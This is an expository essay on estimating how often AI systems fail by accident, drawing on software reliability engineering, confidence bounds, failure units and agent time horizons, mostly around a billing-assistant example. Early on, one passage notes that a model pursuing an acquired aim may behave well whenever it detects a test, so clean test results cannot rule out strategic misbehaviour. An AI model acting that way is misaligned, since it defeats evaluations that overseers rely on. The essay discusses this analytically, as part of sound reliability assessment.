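# Estimating how often AI systems fail by accident from tests on ordinary inputs

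## Accidental failures and why they are treated as random

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually tests the system on a sample of ordinary inputs, meaning the questions, documents or tasks that users are likely to bring, and counts how often the output is badly wrong. It uses that count to estimate how often the system will fail by accident in use. Software reliability engineers have been making this kind of estimate, and arguing about it, since the 1970s for telephone exchanges, nuclear plants and aircraft. Most of their work also applies to language models, as do the arguments about it.

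*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a language model, that answers customers' questions about their bills. It reads a restricted summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, then answers the question or recommends handing the case to a human. It cannot change anything in the account. Suppose the developer tests such an assistant on 3,000 logged conversations and finds no serious failure, and the company then uses it for 500,000 conversations a month. The company's managers would like to believe that serious failures will be about as rare in the 500,000 as they were in the 3,000. Whether the test justifies this belief depends on what the claim means and on several conditions that the test cannot check.

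### What counts as an accident

A system fails when it does not provide the service it is supposed to provide under stated conditions, so someone has to write down what that service is. For the billing assistant, Zhao's candidates for a serious failure include materially incorrect guidance about a bill, disclosure of private account information, and a false report that a dispute is over. An awkward phrase would not be a serious failure. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output was a failure. Reliability engineers call it an "oracle".

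A fault is the defect that causes a failure. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, distinguish a failure, which is an event during a run of the program, from a fault, which is what a programmer must correct to keep that failure from happening again. In a neural network there is rarely a line of code to correct, so "fault" roughly means a class of inputs to which the network has learned the wrong response.

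Reliability engineers use the term "demand" for one complete unit of use on which the system can succeed or fail, such as a single query, a conversation or a whole task. For the billing assistant, the natural choice is the conversation, which in Zhao's version starts with a new request and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is handed over to a human, gives up, or reaches a limit on the number of turns. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in actual use, so it must include how often customers ask each thing as well as what they might ask. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn from this profile.

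A failure is accidental if no person or search process chose the input to cause it. If a customer happens to word a question in a way that makes the assistant reveal another customer's address, that is an accident. If the customer posts the wording on a forum and strangers copy it to collect addresses, the later failures are misuse. The text is the same in both cases, but the operational profile no longer indicates how often the system will receive it. This is why *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves malicious actors to security research and treats reliability as something that can be examined in benign use. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work protects the surroundings from the system,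 and security work protects the system from its surroundings.

Strategic misbehaviour by the model falls outside the definition for a different reason. The harmful output serves an aim the model has acquired, and the model may behave well whenever it detects a test. In that case, we would expect a clean record on 3,000 test conversations from both a safe model and an unsafe one, so counting accidents cannot rule out strategic misbehaviour.

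### Why a fixed program has a failure probability

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) that newcomers often ask why the study of software reliability needs probability. A conventional program does not wear out. If it fails on a particular combination of input, internal state and timing, it will fail on that combination every time until somebody removes the fault, and a program with no faults will never fail.

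Accidental failures are treated as random because the use of the program is uncertain. Nobody knows which untried inputs would trigger a fault, since a developer who knew would fix it, and nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. Zhao uses the standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is what the assessor does not know about the program, and aleatory uncertainty is the chance involved in which inputs it will receive.

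The arithmetic is short. Write P(x) for the probability of demand x under the operational profile, and let F(x) equal 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand is

p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

the sum running over all possible demands. Nothing in F is random. All the chance comes in through P. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes down the same sum for trained neural networks in aircraft. A network that has stopped learning is a fixed function, always right or always wrong on a given input, and it still has a failure probability because its inputs follow a distribution.

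Suppose the billing assistant mishandles every bill that spans a tariff change and handles everything else correctly. If one conversation in 5,000 concerns such a bill, p is 0.0002, and the company should expect about 100 failures a month. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would more likely than not contain no such bill. If a second company installs the same assistant but changes its tariffs more often, so that one conversation in 200 concerns such a bill, it should expect 2,500 failures a month at the same volume. The difference is due entirely to P, since the software is the same. A failure probability therefore depends on both the system and how it is used, and a reported figure is incomplete without a description of that use.

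Language models add a second source of chance. They produce text piece by piece, and the program usually picks each piece by a random draw from a distribution that the network has computed, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. In the formula, F(x) is then no longer just 0 or 1 but the probability of failure on demand x, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The sum still gives p, but p doesn't show whether failures are concentrated on a few demands or spread across all of them. An assistant that always fails on one demand in 5,000 has the same p as an assistant that fails on every demand with probability 1 in 5,000, and only repeated runs of the same demands can distinguish them.

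In this respect, AI systems differ from older software only in degree. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, remarks that engineers often cannot reproduce a failure of conventional software either, because it depended on what other programs on the same computer were doing at the time. Littlewood sees this as a further reason to describe failures with probabilities.

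### Why counting bugs does not measure reliability

If failures depend on how often users run into a fault, the number of faults may be a poor guide to how often a system fails. The classic evidence is a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. Adams sorted each product's faults into eight classes by how long a fault would take, on average, to cause a failure in use. In Adams's table, which Littlewood reproduces, between 31 and 34 per cent of each product's faults fell into the slowest class, where the mean time was 60,000 months, or about 5,000 years, for a single user. The fastest class had a mean time of 19 months and contained at most about one per cent of any product's faults.

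Multiplying each class's share of the faults by its failure rate gives its relative contribution to the failures. For the first product in the table, the slowest third of the faults accounts for less than one per cent of the failures, while the two fastest classes together hold about two per cent of the faults and account for roughly two thirds of the failures. In Zhao's example, removing a hundred "5,000-year" faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

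Rare faults can still cause harm, because the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use. A fault that one user would meet once in 5,000 years will turn up about once a year among 5,000 users, and a service with 500,000 conversations a month gives even a rare fault many chances to occur.

Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report a case study that followed two releases of a large commercial system, module by module. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. Ranking the modules' reliability by the number of faults found before release would therefore have put them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Testers had probably worked hardest on the modules where they found the most faults, and so removed most of the faults there, but Fenton and Neil had no data on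 testing effort to confirm this. They do not claim that the result holds for other systems.

Much of the confusion comes from conflating two kinds of testing. In debug testing, or fault-finding, the tester picks hard, odd or suspicious inputs to provoke failures, because each failure leads to a fault that somebody can remove. In acceptance testing, the tester treats the system as if it were already in service, draws inputs as users would send them, and asks whether the results support a claim about future failures. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, and acceptance testing to the driving test. Musa and Ackerman had already separated the two in 1989 and assigned reliability measurement mostly to acceptance testing.

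For AI systems, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) is fault-finding. Zhao places benchmarks made of difficult, hand-picked tasks closer to fault-finding too. Forty failures in a thousand hostile prompts show that faults exist, but are almost no use for estimating how many customers will meet one. To estimate a rate from such results, a tester needs some way of converting test frequencies to frequencies in use. In one project that Musa and Ackerman describe, engineers cut repetition out of the test cases to save time, and therefore expected half as many failures per hour in operation as in the test. The corrected rate is only as accurate as that factor of two. The developer is using the 3,000 logged conversations as an acceptance test, and they need no such factor if they really are a random draw from the assistant's future work.

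### The dispute over statistics for design faults

Some engineers accept none of this. Safety standards distinguish random hardware failures, which come from wear, corrosion or radiation, from systematic failures, which come from design mistakes. Khlaaf cites ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, which defines a systematic software failure as one that has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Many engineers conclude that failure rates apply only to hardware.

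Safety standards disagree about whether to assign failure rates to software. In civil aviation, Pai explains, hardware must meet numerical limits on failure, while software must be developed with a level of rigour that matches the severity of what could go wrong. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, explicitly warns against inferring a failure rate from that level of rigour. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, instead recommends probabilistic testing of software and includes a table of how much failure-free operation a given reliability claim requires.

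Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, criticize the table and the reasoning behind it. The usual model treats each execution of a program as a Bernoulli trial, which has two outcomes and the same chance of failure every time, like the toss of a biased coin. Daniels and Tudor accept the two outcomes but reject the constant chance. One of their example programs adds one to a counter on every run, and the counter overflows after 65,535. The program succeeds 65,535 times in a row, which would make a statistician very confident in it, but it is certain to fail on the next run. Another program cannot handle 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and would have failed the next day. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each can show what one copy will do over a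 million hours. Instead of statistics, they recommend better requirements and mathematical proof that the software meets them. Tudor's company makes a tool for such proofs. They point to nearly thirty years in which no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under the aviation guidance failed to meet its requirements.

Littlewood had answered the general objection more than two decades earlier. In his account, "systematic" means only that a fault produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. The failure process, which is the pattern of failures a user sees over months of operation, is still uncertain because nobody can say when those circumstances will next occur.

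Two papers reply directly to Daniels and Tudor's examples. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. If each trial starts from the same known state, with memory and registers at zero, the counter never reaches its limit. Otherwise, the trials depend on each other, and no competent statistician would use the coin model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year case a textbook mistake because the program's behaviour depends on the date and the tester did not sample the dates. They add that the appeal to thirty years of safe flying is itself a loose statistical argument.

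Supporters of statistical testing also have a case where it worked. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, which has a separate hard-wired system as backup, had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this requirement. Supporters have acknowledged since 1993 that testing before service cannot establish the failure rates required in aviation, around one failure in a billion flight hours.

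The replies seem right in principle. Even if a fault always causes a failure when triggered, the trigger can arrive unpredictably, and probability is the ordinary way to handle that. But the examples still matter almost as much in practice. In each, somebody believed that a condition held when it did not, and the conditions were easier to defend at Sizewell than they are for a chatbot. Demands on a reactor protection system are rare, perhaps a year apart, and engineers have studied the plant for decades, whereas the billing assistant answers the public. Proof is not much of an alternative for the assistant, because nobody has a formal specification of a good answer to an annoyed customer.

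Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if its failures were random does not uncover the design problems that cause them. That is true, and it is a reason to do fault-finding as well. She also argues that developers of general-purpose models have not defined the conditions under which the models are meant to operate, which makes assessing their risk intractable. This objection is more serious, because the sum that defines p needs P, which comes from the operational profile. A billing assistant is narrow enough to have such a profile, but for a general chatbot someone would first have to define ordinary use.

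Aviation may be moving towards combining numerical targets with its usual process rigour. Pai expects regulators to require both for machine-learned components. In Pai's worked example, a network that spots no-entry signs on airport taxiways is allowed to contribute a failure on at most two flights in 10,000.

### Four assumptions behind the billing assistant's record

Both sides agree that the numbers can be trusted only as far as the conditions behind them hold. Ladkin concedes to Daniels and Tudor that nobody can simply look up a figure in the IEC 61508 table and apply it to a program. The book chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* states the conditions strictly: exactly the same software version throughout, exactly the same operating conditions as in the intended use, and perfect detection of failures. For the billing assistant, extrapolating from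 3,000 clean conversations to 500,000 a month requires four assumptions.

- The sample is representative. Each kind of conversation turns up in the test about as often as it will in use. If the logs come from the spring, they may hold few of the questions that customers ask about their year-end statements.
- The situation is stationary, which means that the assistant, its use and its surroundings do not change between the test and the months that the claim covers. A new version of the model would break this assumption, and so might a new tariff.
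- Failures are independent: given the failure probability, the outcome of one conversation says nothing about the outcome of another. One outdated policy document could spoil hundreds of conversations in an afternoon.
- The judge is accurate, and so labels every serious failure as a failure and nothing else. When the count is zero, a single failure that a tired reviewer passed over is enough to change the result.

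A larger test of 30,000 conversations would reduce sampling uncertainty, but, as Zhao points out, more observations do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile, a biased judge or a mistaken assumption of independence.

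## Failure probabilities per query, per hour and per deployment

A company that says its assistant fails on fewer than one conversation in 1,000 has left out most of what a customer or regulator needs to check the claim. Zhao supplies the missing parts in an example claim for the billing assistant. The company may accept one version of the service, for one population of customers, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. "Serious" means level 3 or higher on a written severity scale. The decision holds for a stated period, and lapses sooner if the service or its use changes beyond stated limits.

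Each of these parts can change the measured rate. The version includes the model, its standing instructions, the settings for random word choice, the documents it can retrieve, the filters on its output and its permissions. The definition of a conversation needs to state when it ends and how each kind of ending is scored. If one customer in 50 gives up halfway and the company scores that as a serious failure, abandoned conversations alone take up 2 of the 2.5 percentage points. Zhao also assigns separate version numbers to the severity scale and the judge, because a stricter scale can raise the measured rate even when the service hasn't changed.

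Zhao then illustrates the rule with a made-up test result, in which the estimated failure probability is 1.8 per cent and the upper bound is 2.9 per cent. The company should not accept the service, even though the estimate is under the 2.5 per cent limit, because the rule applies to the bound. The result does not show that the true rate is above 2.5 per cent, but the company has too little evidence to claim that it is under the limit.

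The 2.5 per cent limit is hypothetical, and Zhao does not recommend it. At 500,000 conversations a month, it would allow up to 12,500 serious failures, which few managers would guess from the percentage.

### How safety standards choose the unit

Reliability engineers distinguish systems that act only on demand from systems that run continuously. Reactor shutdown software acts only when the reactor must be shut down, so engineers state its probability of failure on demand. A flight-control computer runs throughout a flight, so they state its failures per hour. IEC 61508 uses both measures to define four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Both measures count only dangerous failures, meaning those that stop the system from performing its safety function when it has to.

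| Level | Demands come at most once a year: dangerous failures per demand | Demands come more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

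The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A system that receives one demand every 10,000 hours and fails on one demand in ten will fail dangerously about once in 100,000 hours, so it sits at the bottom of level 1 on either measure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives 100,000 hours without failure, more than 11 years, as the lowest reliability that the standard recognises for critical hardware.

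At about one demand a year, the Sizewell B limit of one failure in 1,000 demands means one failure in 1,000 years. If the billing assistant also failed on one demand in 1,000, it would fail about once every 90 minutes, because it handles about 685 conversations an hour. It would sit on the border between levels 2 and 3 in the left-hand column of the table, but in the right-hand column it would fail nearly 70,000 times as often as level 1 allows. The same software can therefore look very good or very bad depending on whether failures are counted per demand or per hour. Under the standard, the left-hand column can't be used for the assistant, because it applies only where demands come at most once a year. The comparison is only an illustration, since a wrong answer about a bill is not a dangerous failure in the standard's sense and nobody would certify the assistant this way.

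Civil aviation sets its best-known safety target per flight hour. Regulators call a failure condition catastrophic if it would be likely to destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, and they want its average probability to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the European guidance on this rule, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

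The target therefore covers one condition on one aircraft, so fleet operators have to multiply it by their total flight hours and the number of conditions. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year and only just meets the target would lose an aircraft to any given condition once in 100 years on average. With 100 such conditions, it would lose an average of one aircraft a year.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli converted a failure probability per flight into one per input. They allowed a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Software that takes in new readings ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs on such a flight, so the probability that any one input causes a failure can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵,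 or about three in a million billion.

### The conversions and what they assume

Over n demands, the expected number of failures is np, where p is again the probability of failure on demand. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because each demand succeeds with probability 1 − p, and a clean record needs all n to succeed. If a system processes K inputs an hour for t hours, then n = Kt. When p is small, the chance of at least one failure is very close to

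1 − e^(−Kpt),

where Kp is the failure rate per hour. As long as Kpt is itself small, this is roughly Kpt, so engineers can simply multiply the hourly rate by the hours.

If 3,000 independent conversations produce no failures, the standard upper bound on the probability of failure per conversation is about 0.1 per cent at 95% confidence. The table shows a failure probability at that bound in other units, assuming that a typical customer has four conversations a year.

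| Unit | With p at the bound of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure |
| One customer, over a year | 0.4 per cent chance of at least one |
| The whole service, for an hour | 0.7 failures expected |
| The whole service, for a month | 500 failures expected |
| The whole service, for a year | 6,000 failures expected |

A customer could reasonably accept the risk in the second row, but the manager who has to answer complaints is concerned with the fourth. For an even chance of a month with no serious failure, the company would need p to be about one in 720,000, and for a 95 per cent chance, one in ten million. A test of 3,000 conversations with no failures cannot show that p is anywhere near that low.

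*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* uses reliability in the engineers' strict sense, defining it for a language model as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure. If tasks are independent and each fails with probability p, the reliability over n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure probability of 0.1 per cent per conversation, the billing assistant has a 90 per cent chance of completing its next 100 conversations without failure, a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000, and almost no chance of completing a month's worth.

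The expected number of failures, np, needs the fewest assumptions. Expected values add up whether or not the failures are independent, and np is correct even if some conversations are much harder than others, as long as p is the average over the conversations that actually arrive. If p is at most 0.1 per cent, the expected number is at most 500 a month. The actual number can exceed 500. It will rarely differ from the expected number by more than about 45 if failures are independent, but if they arrive in batches, it could be zero one month and thousands the next.

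The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that all the assistant's serious failures come from bad updates to its policy documents, which occur at random about once a month and each cause serious failures in 500 conversations. The expected number of failures in a month is still 500, but the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent, whereas the formula gives practically 100 per cent. Without assuming independence, the company can say only that the chance of at least one failure lies between p and np (or 1, if np is larger than 1). The upper limit never understates the chance, and it is often good enough when np is small.

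The formula holds even when some conversations are harder than others, provided each is a fresh random draw from the operational profile, because each then has the same chance of failure before its content is known. It goes wrong when demands of unequal difficulty come in groups, such as the steps of a task. Suppose a task has two independent steps, one that fails 20 per cent of the time and one that never fails. The average failure probability per step is 10 per cent, so the formula gives a 19 per cent chance that the task fails, slightly below the true 20 per cent. When whole tasks differ in difficulty, the formula instead overestimates the chance of failure, often badly, because failures are concentrated in the hard tasks.

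The exponential formula for hours also requires p to stay constant over time. Butler and Finelli note that if p changes, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of the mission, after putting the system into the state it would have reached by then. Long conversations and long agent tasks raise the same difficulty, because what the model has already written becomes part of its next input.

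### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or filling in forms. Suppose the company lets a later version of its assistant process refunds, and each refund takes 50 steps. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error, independent of the others, the chance that a refund goes wrong is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent. To keep that chance to 0.1 per cent, the developer would need to reduce the error rate to about one in 50,000 steps.

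This calculation treats every error as final. Agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so a task is less likely to fail than the formula implies. Early mistakes can also cause later ones, so the steps aren't independent. The hierarchical approach excludes agent workflows for this reason and assumes a fresh session for every task. Zhao suggests treating the agent's whole run, from instruction to stopping point, as the unit. The judge then has to check the agent's actions as well as its final answer, since an agent can issue the right refund after deleting someone else's record.

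Averages over different agents can mislead too. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success on 42 per cent of 8-step tasks and 24 per cent of 100-step tasks. Raising 0.61 to the power of the number of steps would instead give 2 per cent at 8 steps and almost zero at 100. Averaging over agents of very different quality could explain the difference. If one agent gets 99 per cent of its steps right and another gets 23 per cent, their average is 0.61. Averaged over both agents, the success rate would be about 46 per cent on 8-step tasks and 18 per cent on 100-step tasks, with nearly all the successes coming from the better agent. The average reliability per step would be of little help to someone choosing between the two.

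### Weekly users and messages

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress, both per weekly user and per message. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week and in 0.01 per cent of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares were 0.15 per cent of users and 0.03 per cent of messages. The rate for psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message, and would mean 70,000 people among every 100 million weekly users.

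The share of users is larger than the share of messages because a user is counted after one such message in a week. The size of the difference depends on how the messages cluster among users, so neither share can be calculated from the other alone. Suppose the average user sends 20 messages a week. If the messages with signs of psychosis or mania were spread independently across users, about 0.2 per cent of users would send at least one. The reported figure of 0.07 per cent would instead mean that each of these users sends about three on average.

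Rates given in different units may also count different things, as OpenAI's figures on suicide do. The company estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The message figure therefore covers a wider range of signs than the user figure.

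These numbers describe what users bring to ChatGPT, which is part of its operational profile, but not how often it responds badly. The failure rate per message is the share of such messages multiplied by the probability of a bad response to them. OpenAI reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80 per cent after an update, but not how common they were in ordinary traffic before it. OpenAI also reports that the updated model met its standards in 92 per cent of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health. However, it chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The remaining 8 per cent therefore cannot be used as the probability of a bad response in this calculation.

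### Task length as a unit

The most widely quoted measure for agents that write software uses the length of the task instead of the number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

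Failure here means the agent did not complete the task. Most such failures are harmless, so a time horizon is not an accident rate, but it raises the same question of how to convert a figure for one length of use into a figure for another.

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems solved by an agent as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 agents could have shared the work. In a long task, each stage depends on what came before, such as debugging a complex system where every repair exposes a new problem. The billing assistant's 500,000 conversations are like the 1,000 separate problems. Each is short, so even 500,000 of them don't show how the assistant would handle a dispute that took three weeks.

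Toby Ord, a philosopher, proposed a simple rule for converting between task lengths in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given that the attempt has not failed yet. Ord suggested that it is constant for each agent, with minutes measured in human working time. The reasoning is that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and longer tasks have more of them. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and succeeds on a task of length t with probability

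S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the exponential formula again, with ln 2/h as the failure rate. Under this model the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 80 per cent on tasks of almost 9 hours, but 99 per cent only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

Ord thought that the model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, and withdrew it in February 2026. The evidence that changed Ord's mind was a fit of METR's data to a Weibull curve,

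S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the direction in which the hazard moves. With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have proved little. But k was significantly below 1 for every model, and usually close to 0.6, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports. For humans it was about 0.37.

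With k = 0.6, the agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a minute and a half. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord leans towards the Weibull as more plausible, but concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons. METR does not publish them. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

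The falling hazard may also result from mixing tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks, the hard ones, and ten hours on the other half, the easy ones. The hazard within every task is constant. Yet success over all tasks drops from 100 to 72 per cent in the first hour, and later takes ten hours to halve, from 25 per cent at hour 10 to 12.5 per cent at hour 20. The overall hazard falls because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (not the Zhao of the billing example) proved a stronger result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If the difficulty of tasks can vary freely, a Weibull fit with k below 1 is consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

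METR's results suggest that tasks differ a great deal in difficulty. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on around a third, never succeeded on another third, and succeeded on some runs but not others for the rest. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in difficulty during a task, but only if we assume that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be in a short one.

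Ruiqi Zhao tested that assumption on an artificial task in which a program could check each step. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read in the longer version. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* likewise concludes that the hazard rises as a task goes on, and advises companies to plan for less than the simple formula gives. For now, constant hazard is best treated as a rough first guess. It is particularly unsafe for estimating a long task's reliability from a short test, because the task's length seems to change how reliable each step is.

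Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rose steadily elsewhere. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human timings are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves.

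The choice of tasks may matter more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and have clear success criteria. A company that wants to know how long a task it can safely give an agent will have to test the agent on a sample of its own tasks.

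## From a count of test failures to a bound on the failure rate

Suppose all four assumptions hold for the billing assistant, including the doubtful one that failures are independent. The 3,000 logged conversations are then independent draws, each with the same probability p of a serious failure, and the chance that none of them contains one is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is less than one in a trillion if p is 1 per cent, but 55 per cent if p is 0.02 per cent. A test with no serious failures is therefore very strong evidence against a high failure probability but weak evidence against a low one.

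To get a bound, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean test would have had only a 5 per cent chance. For n tests, that value solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is very close to 3/n. This is the rule of three. For the billing assistant the exact bound is 0.0998 per cent, and the rule gives 0.1 per cent.

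Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet gone wrong. The best-known discussion is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes their warning that seeing no bad events does not show that the risk is zero. If a surgeon's first 30 patients have no complications, the rule of three still allows a risk of 10 per cent.

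The 95% confidence describes the method. If someone computes such bounds for many systems, at most about one in 20 of the bounds will be below the system's true failure rate. This does not mean that this particular assistant has a 95% probability of having a failure rate under 0.1%, because that probability also depends on which values of p were plausible before the test. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound to audit a detector of AI-written text, explicitly warns against that reading.

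### When the test finds failures

If the test finds x failures, the tester looks for the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have had a 5 per cent chance. This is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the solution of

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where i runs from 0 to x and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With x = 0 it reduces to the earlier equation.

| Serious failures in 3,000 conversations | Observed share | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Failures expected per month at the bound |
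|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 per cent | 500 |
| 1 | 0.03 per cent | 0.16 per cent | 790 |
| 2 | 0.07 per cent | 0.21 per cent | 1,050 |
| 5 | 0.17 per cent | 0.35 per cent | 1,750 |
| 10 | 0.33 per cent | 0.56 per cent | 2,820 |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half. The company would need about 4,740 conversations in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1 per cent.

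These bounds also require the company to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose that it instead adjusts the assistant after every serious failure and starts again with 3,000 new conversations. If none of the adjustments helps and p stays at 0.1 per cent, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing no serious failures, and the company will more likely than not get such a result within 14 attempts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a more cautious rule, due to Littlewood and Wright. The tester keeps the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assumes that the repair changed nothing. In one of their examples, a system that would have passed after 4,602 demands without failure needs 9,229 demands in total if one of them fails.

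### How many clean tests a claim needs

An upper bound on the failure rate that is ten times lower requires ten times as many tests with no failures. The last column of the table shows how long the billing assistant would take to receive that many customer conversations.

| Upper bound on p at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests needed | Time at 500,000 conversations a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4.4 hours |
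| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1.8 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 18 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 5 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 50 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 500 years |

For 99% confidence, every figure goes up by about 54%. The same arithmetic applies to miles that driverless cars travel without a crash.

Modest claims need few tests. Showing that p is below the hypothetical 2.5 per cent limit in Zhao's billing example takes only 119 clean conversations. But for an even chance of a month without any serious failure, p must be about one in 720,000, and showing that takes about 2.2 million clean conversations. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

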